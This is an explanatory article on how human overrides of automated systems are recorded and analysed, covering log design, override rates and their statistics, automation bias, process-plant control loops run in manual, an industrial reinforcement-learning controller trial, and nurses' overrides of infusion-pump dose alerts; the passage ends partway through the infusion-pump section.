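# Human override of autonomous machines: how it is logged and what it shows about control design

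## What counts as an override, what is recorded and what a rate can show

An override is a human act that replaces, blocks or cancels what an automated controller is doing or is about to do. A driver overrides cruise control by braking, a pilot overrides the autopilot by pulling against it, and a nurse overrides a pump by confirming a dose it has warned against. Most automated machines let people override them in some way, and many log each override. Manufacturers, employers and regulators then count the entries. A low count may mean that the machine suits its work, as they often assume, but it may also mean that operators have stopped watching the machine, that their manager dislikes interruptions, or that they switched the machine off at the start of the shift.

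"Override" can also refer to a machine overriding a person. *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, 2009) explored systems in which the automation does this only when the risk is grave, and only to restore a safe state. "Automatic intervention" is a better name for that. A log that counted both as overrides would combine these interventions with cases of people correcting machines.

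### Three events that are not overrides

A handover request is a call by the system for a human to take control (car rules call it a transition demand). *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance on autonomous vehicles by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, separates the takeover that follows such a request from one a driver starts unprompted. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems in general, between taking over when a system reaches the limit of its competence and spotting a bad output and deciding whether to override it. Many handover requests mean that the system often meets conditions it cannot handle and detects them, while many overrides mean that people often step in where the system would have carried on. California's reports on test cars call both disengagements.

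Standing disablement means switching the automation off for a period. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) mentions an automated plant whose operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers stayed on site. An override log from such a night would hold at most one entry, even though the operators had rejected the controller altogether.

An emergency stop ends the task, whereas an override usually keeps it going under human direction. The EU's AI Act covers them in separate clauses. One requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and the other that they can use a stop button to bring it to a halt in a safe state (consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page). The Act applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's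 *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Some machines cannot be halted safely. Bainbridge points out that an aircraft in the air needs stabilising and cannot be shut down. People also press stop buttons for reasons unrelated to the controller's judgement, such as a hand too close to a blade.

### What a log entry needs

| Field | What goes missing without it |
|---|---|
| Time | The order of events: whether the human acted before or after the machine changed course |
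| Machine state (mode, speed, load, sensor readings) | The conditions that lead to overrides, and whether the automation was on at all |
| Automatic command | Any basis for working out what would have happened without the override |
| Human action (which control, how hard, how long) | The difference between a nudge and a full takeover |
| Reason | The difference between disagreement, practice, habit and a foot that slipped |
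| Outcome | Any check on whether the override helped |
| Software version | The difference between a current fault and one that engineers have already repaired |

An override was warranted if things would have gone worse without it, and the automatic command and the outcome matter most for deciding this. Because the decision depends on something that never happened, it needs a stated test. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, in a 2016 report for RAND, an American research institute, describe how developers of driverless cars can work out what the car would have done without the intervention and whether a crash would have followed. They can do this only if the car stored what it sensed and what it was about to do. A contributor to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, makes a point about AI systems generally that is hard to dispute, which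 is that some facts exist only at the moment of the event and nobody can reconstruct them afterwards unless the system recorded them then.

The reason for an override is the only field a machine can't fill in by itself. Gaube and colleagues include it in their template for documenting oversight, as a record of the rationale for later audit. But the entry may not be very informative. Plants used to make operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention, and Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staff on a busy ward or flight deck could easily pick from a menu of reasons with as little attention.

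Recording the software version matters when someone pools, say, two years of override data. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes the best case for any argument from past operation as "invariance of everything", since only then is all the evidence certainly relevant. An update that changes how the controller behaves breaks that condition, and without a version number an analyst can't tell which records came before the update. Laws now require recorders in some automated vehicles and specify which fields they record.

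### From a count to a rate

A count of overrides doesn't show how often people override a machine unless the operating hours are also known. Forty overrides in a month is one every ten hours if a single machine ran for 400 hours, but one every 200 hours if a fleet ran for a total of 8,000. RAND makes the same point about human drivers, who have many crashes, but few relative to the nearly 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year.

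The override rate is the number of overrides divided by some measure of exposure, and the choice of measure can change how machines compare. Suppose one pump raises 1,000 warnings a month and nurses override 900, while another raises 10 and nurses override 9. Both pumps have a 90% override rate per warning, but the first interrupts nurses a hundred times as often each month. Exposure also has to exclude time when the automation was off. Twelve overrides in a 720-hour month come to one every 60 hours, but if operators kept the controller in manual for 480 of those hours, the rate is one every 20 hours of automatic operation.

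### Two machines with the same rate

Even a well-constructed rate mixes several things together. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a controller's actions are wrong. Operators override a fraction $H$ of the wrong ones (the hit rate) and a fraction $F$ of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). The override rate is then

$$R = pH + (1-p)F.$$

The log gives $R$. It does not give $p$, $H$ or $F$, and any number of combinations produce the same $R$.

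$H$ depends on whether the operator notices the error, is willing to act on it, and manages to work the control in time. If operators notice 80% of errors, are willing to act on 70% of those, and succeed in 90% of the attempts, $H$ is about 50%. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use terms from signal detection theory, the standard account of how people pick a signal out of noise. These include sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell an error from a correct output, and response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the evidence they perceive.

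Willingness to override depends heavily on the employer. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), people hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, feel unqualified to challenge it, or have an interface with poor tools for intervening. In Poland's public employment service, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides of an algorithm that sorted job seekers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks that overseers know they may override, that they train on cases known to be wrong, and that overriding not harm their careers where the employer measures throughput. Each of these measures could raise an override rate without any change in the machine.

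Take two invented systems, A and B. Each performs 1,000 automatic actions, and operators override 50 of them, a rate of 5%.

| | Operator overrode it | Operator let it stand |
|---|---|---|
| Automation wrong | A: 9, B: 45 | A: 1, B: 105 |
| Automation right | A: 41, B: 5 | A: 949, B: 845 |

System A suits its task. It is wrong in 1% of its actions, and the operator leaves one error uncorrected in the whole run. System B is wrong in 15% of its actions, and its operators leave 105 errors uncorrected.

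Reviewers who judged each override afterwards would find 45 real errors in B's log and 9 in A's, and so would rank the machines correctly. But they would put B's error rate at 4.5% when it is 15%, because an override log leaves out the actions that operators let stand. Reviewing a random sample of 100 of those actions from each machine would turn up about 11 errors for B and most likely none for A. This check takes little work, provided reviewers can tell a wrong action from a right one after the fact.

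The table also allows a verdict on the operators. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the usual formulas, in which $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

Here $d'$ is sensitivity, and a higher $c$ means more reluctance to act. A's operators have a $d'$ of about 3.0 and a $c$ of about 0.2, while B's have a $d'$ of about 2.0 and a $c$ of about 1.5. So B's operators are worse at telling good actions from bad and much more reluctant to step in.

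Whether System A's 41 needless overrides are a fault depends on how much is at stake in a needless override compared with a missed error. In the same paper, the threshold of evidence for overriding that maximises expected value is the odds that an action is right, multiplied by the ratio of the stakes in a needless override to the stakes in a missed error. For System A the odds are 99 to 1. If the stakes are equal, an operator should wait for evidence that is 99 times likelier under an error than under a correct action. If a missed error matters 99 times as much, the threshold falls to 1, and the operator should override on any evidence that favours an error. When an override takes two seconds and a missed error kills someone, good practice will produce many needless overrides.

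### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) distinguishes the two kinds of failure in the bad cells of the table. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. It belongs in the cell where the automation is wrong and the operator doesn't override it. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and it shows up as overrides of correct actions or as automation left switched off. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an example of each. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation failed and the crew did not intervene. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers, which reduced the controllers' potential benefit.

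False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the hazard is. Suppose a hazard is present in one check out of 1,000, and an alarm sounds in 99% of hazardous checks and 1% of safe ones. Over 1,000 checks, it will sound about once for a real hazard and ten times for nothing. An operator who ignores every alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven. That seems reasonable, but it leaves nobody watching for the hazard.

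Misuse usually results from automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). It produces errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation raised no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. Telling people to be sceptical may not prevent such errors. Bloomfield and colleagues report a case study in health informatics in which operators remained prone to them even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they did not trust the technology.

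### When nobody overrides at all

A log with no overrides still puts an upper bound on the override rate. If overrides occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting that to 5% gives $\lambda n = \ln 20$, or about 3. So after $n$ hours with no overrides, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$ per hour. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the equivalent rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. In their version $n$ is the number of operations, and the rule holds for $n$ above 30.

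After 2,000 hours without an override, the bound is 0.0015 per hour, or one every 667 hours. A machine that runs around the clock could still need about 13 overrides a year. For very rare events, the rule requires a very long record without failures. To show that driverless cars kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure, according to a RAND passage quoted in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian* (Smith, 2018). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

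The bound applies to overrides, but the question is usually about errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers who find a report of zero adverse effects to ask how thorough the detection was, as well as how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. The bound on errors can be adjusted for detection too. If operators override only 30% of errors, as System B's do, 2,000 hours without an override provide as much evidence as 600 hours would if operators overrode every error. The upper bound on errors is then 3/600 per hour, or one every 200 hours.

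### How rare use changes the operator

Bainbridge argued that automation itself lowers $H$, which has so far been a fixed number. She was writing about process plants, where designers automate normal running and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. Manual skill decays without use, particularly the sense of how much to adjust and when. An expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. On taking over, they may set the process oscillating and be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the plant fades in the same way, and so does the operator's picture of its current state. Operators of manual plants would arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but someone who has to take over in a hurry doesn't have that time.

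Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that people can effectively watch a display where little happens for only about half an hour. Automatic control can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Operators mostly take over when conditions are abnormal, so they need more skill than average at a time when they have less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

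One of her remedies was to have operators take manual control for a short period in every shift. A plant that followed this advice would log more overrides than one that did not, and without the reason field an analyst might mistake these practice sessions for dissatisfaction with the automation.

Repairs can reduce overrides by more than they reduce errors. Test drivers report the hazardous behaviour they notice and engineers correct it, so, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, what remains tends to be behaviour that drivers are less able to detect and deal with. Suppose a car makes 70 obvious errors and 30 subtle ones, and drivers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They override 69 times. If engineers then fix every obvious error, the drivers override 6 times on the next run. Overrides have fallen by 91% and errors by 70%, while the share of errors that drivers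 catch has dropped from 69% to 20%.

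## Process plants: controllers that operators keep in manual

The process plants that Bainbridge wrote about run on feedback loops. In a typical loop, a sensor measures something such as the temperature in a vessel, a controller compares the measurement with a target called the setpoint, and the controller's output moves a valve to close the gap. A refinery, chemical plant or paper mill has between 500 and 5,000 of these controllers, according to Desborough and Miller, in *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring*, which draws on the experience of the automation company Honeywell. Nearly all of them compute the output in the same way, known as PID after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

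$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}.$$

Here $e$ is the gap between setpoint and measurement, and $u$ is the controller's output. The three terms respond to the current gap, its accumulated total and how fast it is changing. Engineers tune a controller by choosing the three constants.

In automatic mode the controller positions the valve. In manual mode the operator enters a valve opening and the controller has no effect. Some loops also have a cascade mode, in which another controller supplies the setpoint. A loop's "normal" mode is the one its designers intended, usually automatic or cascade. Switching a loop to manual for two minutes to handle a disturbance is an override, but leaving it in manual for a year is standing disablement.

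### What the plant records

*Sample-Efficient Counterfactual Tuning for Compressor Pressure Control* (2025) reports that a plant's historian, a database of time series, typically stores each loop's measurement, setpoint, output and mode, but often omits the tuning constants. A separate event log holds most alarms, changes to controller settings and operator interventions. Desborough and Miller count it as an intervention when an operator changes a setpoint, switches a controller from automatic to manual, moves a valve directly, or alters the limits or cost inputs of the optimising controllers that sit above the PID loops. Operators make hundreds of these interventions in a shift.

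These records usually lack the operator's reason and the automatic command, both of which an analyst needs to judge an override. The reason, if anyone gives it, is written in a logbook or mentioned in conversation. The automatic command is missing because the control algorithm is out of service in manual. According to a troubleshooting guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2020), the setpoint in most loops follows the measurement while the loop is in manual, so the controller starts with no error when the operator switches it back. This makes the return smooth but leaves no record of what the controller would have done in the meantime.

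Plants rarely analyse the interventions they do record, according to Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) in *Managing the unexpected*. They had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, operate a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a tank failed after a minute, and the researchers timed how long each participant took to switch the nitrogen valve to manual. Switching was the right response, but a participant who never switched would have scored perfectly on a measure of time in automatic.

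### Time in normal mode and switches per day

The commonest measure is the service factor. The AIChE guide suggests taking a week of one-minute data, scoring each sample 1 if the controller was in automatic and actually in use and 0 otherwise, and averaging:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i.$$

The guide rates anything up to 50% as poor, 50% to 90% as non-optimal and more than 90% as good. *Why Are Control Loops Operated in Manual Mode?* (Control Guru, 2014) pairs a similar measure, the percentage of time in normal mode, with a count of mode changes. Plants can count changes per day or per shift, and some divide interventions by the number of operators. In McMillan's *How Can We Improve PID Control Loop Monitoring?*, contributor Michel Ruel also suggests counting operator keystrokes per shift.

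Service factor and the number of mode changes can each mislead on their own. If an operator has to take over a loop 20 times a day for five minutes each time, its service factor is still 93%, which counts as good under the guide. A loop that stays in manual all week has no mode changes, but its service factor is zero.

A composite score called overall controller effectiveness has the same difficulty. Control Global's *New process metric points way through a haze of KPIs* (2025) explains that it combines time in normal mode, time with the output inside its designed range, and time with the measurement near the setpoint. If the three are multiplied, as in the factory-equipment score it is based on, a loop at 90% on each scores 73%, the same as a loop that works perfectly but that operators switch off 27% of the time.

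### Where the 30% figure comes from

Automation companies have long repeated that plants run about 30% of their control loops in manual. ABB Review's *What loops can tell us* (2007) attributed the figure to "estimates", and a Siemens brochure gives about a third, citing unnamed studies. Automation World's *Measure First to Improve Control System Performance* (2014) put it at 20% to 30%. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) repeated 30%, citing a 2015 work by Starr.

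Nash (2020), in *Aggregated PID data provides process manufacturers with new insights*, traces the figure to a 1993 article by David Ender, president of Techmation. Ender reported, based on projects at hundreds of sites, that more than 30% of controllers at a typical plant ran in manual. Nash calls the findings anecdotal because plants then lacked today's historians and software for analysing large numbers of loops. Plants that bring in an outside firm may also have more trouble with their controllers than most.

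Desborough and Miller classified 26,000 PID controllers from several industries, using records gathered over about two years up to 2000, and found 36% "open loop". They counted a controller as open loop if it was in manual, or its output was stuck at a limit, for more than 30% of the samples. Some of these controllers were in their normal mode, such as a bypass controller that the plant uses only at startup, so the 36% includes controllers that operators had not rejected.

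The best newer figure comes from Nash, who runs Control Station, a company that sells loop-monitoring software. Of its customers' loops at 116 plants, 14% were outside normal mode most of the time and another 5% were occasionally.

| Source | Sample | What counted | Share of loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ender, 1993, as reported by Nash | Projects at hundreds of plants | Run in manual rather than normal mode | Over 30% |
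| Desborough and Miller, about 2000 | 26,000 controllers | In manual or stuck at a limit for over 30% of samples | 36% |
| Nash, 2020 | 116 plants | Outside normal mode most of the time | 14% |

Nash credits better equipment for the fall, which may be partly right. But his plants had all bought software that finds loops outside their normal mode. The table's second and third rows also count loops differently, since a loop in manual 40% of the time would count in the second but not the third. *Closing the Gap Between PID Performance and the Bottom Line* (Rice, July 2026) describes a larger collection, covering nearly 200 plants, but doesn't give the share of loops in manual. The food company Cargill keeps its controllers in normal mode more than 95% of the time at sites with Control Station's software, according to Rockwell Automation's *How Cargill Achieves Sustainable Process Optimization*.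 That figure is a share of time, so it can't be compared with the table's percentages of loops.

### Finding out why a loop is in manual

George Buckbee, another contributor to McMillan's discussion, thinks managers should know if 20% of their critical loops are in manual, but he says it would be "a huge mistake" simply to switch them back to automatic. Operators often have a reason for keeping a loop in manual. Nash mentions that some loops run close to a constraint, some controllers have not been retuned since production rates changed, and some operators feel safer when they are in control.

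Operators sometimes put a controller in manual because of a change someone else made. Desborough and Miller describe a night-shift operator who changes a controller's gain to suit maximum production. The day shift, which is trying to save energy and doesn't know about the change, gets a string of alarms, puts the controller in manual and spends the rest of the shift adjusting it by hand. The event log would include both the gain change and the switch to manual, but an engineer who looked only at time in manual would blame the controller.

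The first step is deciding which loops deserve attention. Nicholas Sands, also in McMillan's discussion, compares two loops. A reactor feed is often in manual while the operator keeps moving the valve. A nitrogen purge sits untouched in manual because the plant needs it only during shutdowns. Only the feed loop is likely to be worth the work.

The engineer can then compare the trends in automatic with those in manual, when the valve stays still. Most of the trend signs below come from the AIChE guide, and the last column gives the pattern expected in the event log.

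| Cause | In automatic | In manual, valve held still | Switches to manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad tuning | Oscillation, or a very slow return to setpoint | Oscillation stops | Follow disturbances and setpoint changes |
| Sticking valve | Output forms a sawtooth, measurement a square wave | Oscillation stops | Occur at any production rate |
| Faulty sensor | Valve moves for no reason in the process | Reading is frozen at the end of its scale, very noisy, or flat with sudden jumps | Last a long time |
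| Wrong operating range | Good control at some production rates, poor at others | Nothing unusual | Cluster at certain rates |
| Operator habit | Good control | Nothing unusual | Cluster by shift under the same conditions |

A loop can leave its operating range when its valve is nearly closed or nearly open, where many valves respond poorly, or when the process itself changes. In an ethylene plant's furnace, for example, the reaction absorbs heat during normal production but releases it when the plant burns off coke deposits, so controller settings that suit one don't suit the other. Habit is the hardest cause of manual operation to establish from data, and the AIChE guide recommends talking to operators from several shifts, since they may handle the same problem differently.

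In an invented example, a heater's temperature controller moves a steam valve. The controller is in automatic for 4,032 of the 10,080 one-minute samples in a week, so its service factor is 40%. The event log has 42 switches to manual, spread evenly across shifts and production rates, so habit and a wrong range are unlikely causes. In automatic, the temperature swings with a period of 15 minutes. When the operator holds the valve still, the temperature settles at a steady, plausible value. An upstream disturbance would have kept it swinging, and most sensor faults would still have been visible.

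That leaves tuning and the valve as possible causes, since both kinds of oscillation stop in manual. McMillan quotes rules of thumb for telling them apart by comparing the oscillation's period with the loop's dead time, the delay before the measurement starts to respond to a change. A period shorter than five dead times suggests that the gain is too high, five to ten suggests that the integral action is too fast, and a longer one suggests valve trouble. The heater's dead time is one minute, so its 15-minute period lasts 15 dead times, which points to the valve.

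The shape of the trend is consistent with a sticking valve. While the temperature is below the setpoint, the integral term keeps raising the output, but friction holds the valve in place. When the force is finally enough to free the valve, it jumps too far and the temperature overshoots. The output then falls until the valve jumps back.

To check, the engineer puts the loop in manual and raises the output by 0.2 percentage points at a time. Nothing happens until the seventh step, a total of 1.4 points. A large test movement would have missed the fault, because it applies enough force to move even a very sticky valve. The result exceeds the 1% threshold that Desborough and Miller cite for a healthy valve, but a valve can fail this criterion without limiting control. At a refinery in Durban, all seven suspect valves failed it, but only three were limiting control. The engineer therefore has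 to free the valve and see whether the oscillation stops and the operators leave the loop in automatic.

If they do, the 42 overrides were probably warranted, even though the controller's tuning was fine. The fault may also come back. Desborough and Miller describe a plant where an environmental team tightened the packing around valve stems to stop leaks. Weeks later operators complained of oscillations, and a technician loosened the packing again.

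When tuning is at fault, the repair can be quick. Control Station (2017) describes a plant where a ranking of 176 loops by time in normal mode revealed a group that was always in manual. A few hours of tuning returned them to automatic. Staff could then lower setpoints by an average of 5°F, which cut natural gas use by about 1%, or more than $50,000 a year by the company's figures.

### Loops that are automatic in name only

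Suppose the heater's temperature controller sends a setpoint to a steam-flow controller, which moves the valve. If an operator puts the flow controller in manual, the temperature controller's output has no effect, but its mode may still read "automatic". If the flow controller is in manual for 60% of the week, an analyst who checks only the temperature controller's mode would get a service factor of 100% when the true figure is 40%. The AIChE guide recommends also reading the temperature controller's status and scoring a sample as zero when the status shows that it is only tracking the flow controller.

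Operators can also take back control without putting any loop in manual, so a report that counts only loops in manual would miss these interventions. Some operators repeatedly change a setpoint to speed up the controller's response, which makes setpoint variance unusually high. Others restrict the optimising controllers above the PID loops. Desborough and Miller reported that as many as 30% of these controllers were inoperative, and that operators had made a similar number ineffective by tightly limiting what they could change. Control Guru gives the example of staff who distrust such an optimiser and switch its loops from remote cascade to automatic.

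### Sixty-five switches a day at Marl

Some problems involve several loops. Emerson's *Implement an Effective Loop Tuning Strategy* explains that when engineers tune loops one at a time by feel, the whole process recovers less well from disturbances, and operators often have to put controllers in manual to stabilize it.

A chemical plant in Marl, Germany, had trouble with two linked distillation columns. According to Yokogawa's *Enhancing Automation Performance Reduces Operator Stress*, the supplier collected several weeks of data there in spring 2013 and found that each operator switched between automatic and manual control about 65 times a day. The mean for comparable plants, chosen from about 500 anonymised records, was around 40, and the target was 10.

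These figures come from a vendor, Yokogawa, which set the target at the boundary between the best quarter of the reference plants and the rest. The target therefore shows what some plants achieve, not how many switches are safe. A count per operator also depends on how many loops each operator looks after. Still, the interventions at Marl revealed something that other measures had missed, since the plant's results on Yokogawa's benchmarks for alarms and loop performance were unremarkable.

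A few loops accounted for between a quarter and a third of all interventions. Engineers spent weeks deliberately changing the process, often on night shifts, to learn how it responded. Heat from one column warmed the other, the air coolers' performance varied with the weather, and the nitrogen flow into the main column affected its temperature. The plant set up temporary measurement points, including one for the nitrogen flow, added the outdoor temperature as an input to a control loop, retuned controllers and automated part of the startup.

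The project ended in October 2014. Staff reported much less stress and said the process usually recovered by itself after changes in the weather, although changes in load still needed attention. Yokogawa's account includes trends showing steadier operation but no new count of mode switches, so it's unclear how close the count came to 10.

### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, tried a new kind of controller on a column that purifies butadiene at its Yokkaichi plant because operators so often had to adjust the column by hand. They were adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. They had to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Plant staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*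 that they had tried and failed to automate the valves with conventional and advanced controllers.

Yokogawa's replacement used reinforcement learning, in which software improves its decisions by trial and error. It learned on a simulator built from plant data and did not depend on operators' corrections to the live process. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that, it moved the valves itself within fixed limits, with the existing alarms and automatic shutdowns active. Operators could stop it at any time.

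The controller ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have had to make about 3,360 adjustments in that time. By the $3/n$ bound, 840 hours without a takeover is still compatible with a rate as high as one every 280 hours, or about 31 a year.

One member of staff told Yokogawa that several operators had phoned during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The trial's takeover count was still zero. The trial would have tested the controller better if operators had felt free to stop it without asking, and if the log had included the times they wanted to.

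After maintenance, a revised version started in April 2022 and ran for most of a year. The companies announced its formal adoption in a joint statement on 30 March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). The process stayed stable through seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C, and steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control. That comparison supports the decision to automate the column. It can't show how much of the saving required reinforcement learning, because the baseline was a person adjusting two valves by hand.

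In 2026 an ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's user conference that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model. Control Global's report of the talk, which Yokogawa sponsored, gives no count of manual takeovers since the 2022 trial. Staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation if something goes wrong. Normal operation on this column used to mean adjusting two valves every 15 minutes. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies to operators who no longer do this, but her remedy of regular turns at manual control would make the plant use somewhat more steam.

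## Hospital infusion pumps: dose limits that nurses override

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a set rate. In an ordinary hospital pump, a doctor orders the dose, a nurse programs it, and the pump checks it against limits that the hospital has stored. The pump does not choose the dose itself, unlike a plant controller that decides how far to open a valve, or an insulin pump that sets its own dose. A nurse who overrides the pump is therefore confirming a human command that the machine has warned against.

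Pumps that make this check are called "smart pumps", and nearly all US hospitals use them, according to *Guidelines for Optimizing Safe Implementation and Use of Smart Infusion Pumps* (2020). The guidelines come from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that collects reports of drug errors.

### How the check works

An infusion pump stores its dose limits in a drug library. Each hospital writes its own library, usually with separate versions for care areas such as neonatal intensive care and general wards. For each drug, the library lists the permitted concentrations, the dosing units, and the minimum and maximum doses. The nurse selects the care area, the drug and the concentration, then enters the dose or rate.

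*Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, describes how pumps respond to an out-of-range entry. At a soft limit, the pump shows a warning, and the nurse can confirm the entry and continue. At a hard limit, the nurse has to enter a value within the limits or run the infusion outside the drug library. Some pumps also warn when a nurse changes an infusion's rate by more than a set percentage in one step.

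Suppose a drug has a soft maximum of 5 units an hour and a hard maximum of 10. If a nurse means to enter 4.5 but types 45, the entry exceeds the hard limit. Typing 5.4 by mistake triggers only a soft warning, as does deliberately entering 6 for a patient who has grown tolerant of the drug. If the nurse confirms in both of these cases, the log will contain two overrides that look alike, although only one was a mistake. A nurse who picks the wrong drug from the list and types 4.5 may get no warning, because 4.5 may be a normal dose of that drug.

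In basic mode, the nurse enters everything by hand and the pump does not use the drug library. The only safety feature left is the volume to be infused, according to Melton, Timmons and colleagues (2019) in *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*. Basic mode is equivalent to putting a control loop in manual, except that the nurse chooses it for one infusion at a time. Because hard limits apply only within the library, a nurse can bypass them by using basic mode. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* describes a second way to bypass them. A nurse can select a custom concentration for a drug that has a standard one, and the pump then accepts an error that would have triggered a hard stop at the standard concentration.

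### What the pump records

The pumps in Melton and colleagues' study, at a children's hospital in Cincinnati, logged the pump, the infusion, the patient's record number, the drug, its concentration and rate, every alert, and the time of every action. After an alert, the nurse could override it and proceed with the programming unchanged, reprogram the dose or rate, or cancel and start programming again from the beginning.

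Pump logs omit the clinical reason for a dose. In *The impact of drug error reduction software*, by Sutherland, Gerrard and colleagues, twelve pharmacists rated how dangerous certain blocked doses would have been. They knew the drug, the clinical area, the programmed dose, the limit and how far the dose exceeded it, but not how ill the patient was or what the nurse did next.

Prescribing software often asks doctors why they override an alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* examined 496 such overrides in primary care. The most common reason, at 44%, was "will monitor as recommended". Doctors chose "other" 98 times and typed an explanation in only 18 cases. The same few phrases recur across the 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. A menu of reasons on an infusion pump would probably collect similar answers. Reviewers in the primary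 care study learned more from examining the drug combinations themselves, and judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate.

Pump logs are also hard to combine. Sutherland and colleagues had to write their own database tool and match drug names by hand before they could pool records from two hospital organisations, even though both used the same make of pump. England's health safety investigators have recommended an open standard format for sharing these logs (HSSIB, *NHS Supply Chain*).

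### How often nurses override

Melton and colleagues analysed 370,000 continuous infusion starts from 2014 to 2016 in a neonatal intensive care unit. Nurses overrode 74% of all alerts, and 79% of those for exceeding a soft maximum.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher override rate from a much larger dataset. Across 13.7 million infusions recorded at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020, nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override. All the authors work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer.

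The most recent data come from *Impact of Smart Pump Integration with Electronic Medical Records on Safety Events*, by Afaq, Hu and colleagues. The study covers 1.3 million infusions on Baxter pumps at six University of Texas Medical Branch (UTMB) hospitals from January 2021 to August 2024, before and after the hospitals linked the pumps to their electronic records. Baxter funded one of the researchers. "Good catches", meaning alerts after which the nurse changed the programming, made up 8% of alerts before the link and 6% after. If every hard-limit alert counted as a good catch, nurses overrode about 95% of the other alerts before the link and 96% after.

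| Setting | Alerts per 100 infusions | Alerts in the denominator | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospital, 2013, as reported by Sutherland and colleagues | 2 | All, including hard limits | 66% |
| Neonatal unit, 2014–2016 (Melton and colleagues) | 4 | All, including hard limits | 74% |
| 90 institutions, 2014–2020 (Souza and colleagues) | 33 | Soft limits and rate changes | 96% |
| UTMB before the link, 2021–2022 (Afaq and colleagues) | 56 | Soft limits and rate changes | About 95% |
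| UTMB after the link, 2022–2024 (Afaq and colleagues) | 37 | Soft limits and rate changes | About 96% |

Part of the spread comes from differences in which alerts are counted. In the English hospital, 831 of the 3,700 alerts were for hard limits, which nobody could override. Excluding them raises the override rate from 66% to 85%. The benchmark includes alerts for changing the infusion rate too much in one step, and nurses overrode 98% of those. Doubling the infusion rate of a drug that supports blood pressure can be routine, so many of these alerts give nurses no new information. For soft limits alone, the benchmark's override rate was 93%.

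Even with an override rate of 96%, nurses in the benchmark changed the programming after about 136,000 soft alerts, or roughly one for every 97 infusions run with the library. Nobody knows how many of the original settings would have harmed a patient. But a hospital that switched off soft alerts because nurses override nearly all of them would also lose these corrections.

### Limits that don't fit, or alerts that nobody reads

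A high override rate has two common explanations. The limits may not fit the way the hospital treats its patients, in which case most overrides are correct. Or nurses may have stopped reading the alerts and be overriding dangerous doses along with safe ones. This is alert fatigue, a decline in people's response to repeated alerts. As with the invented Systems A and B, the override rate alone isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

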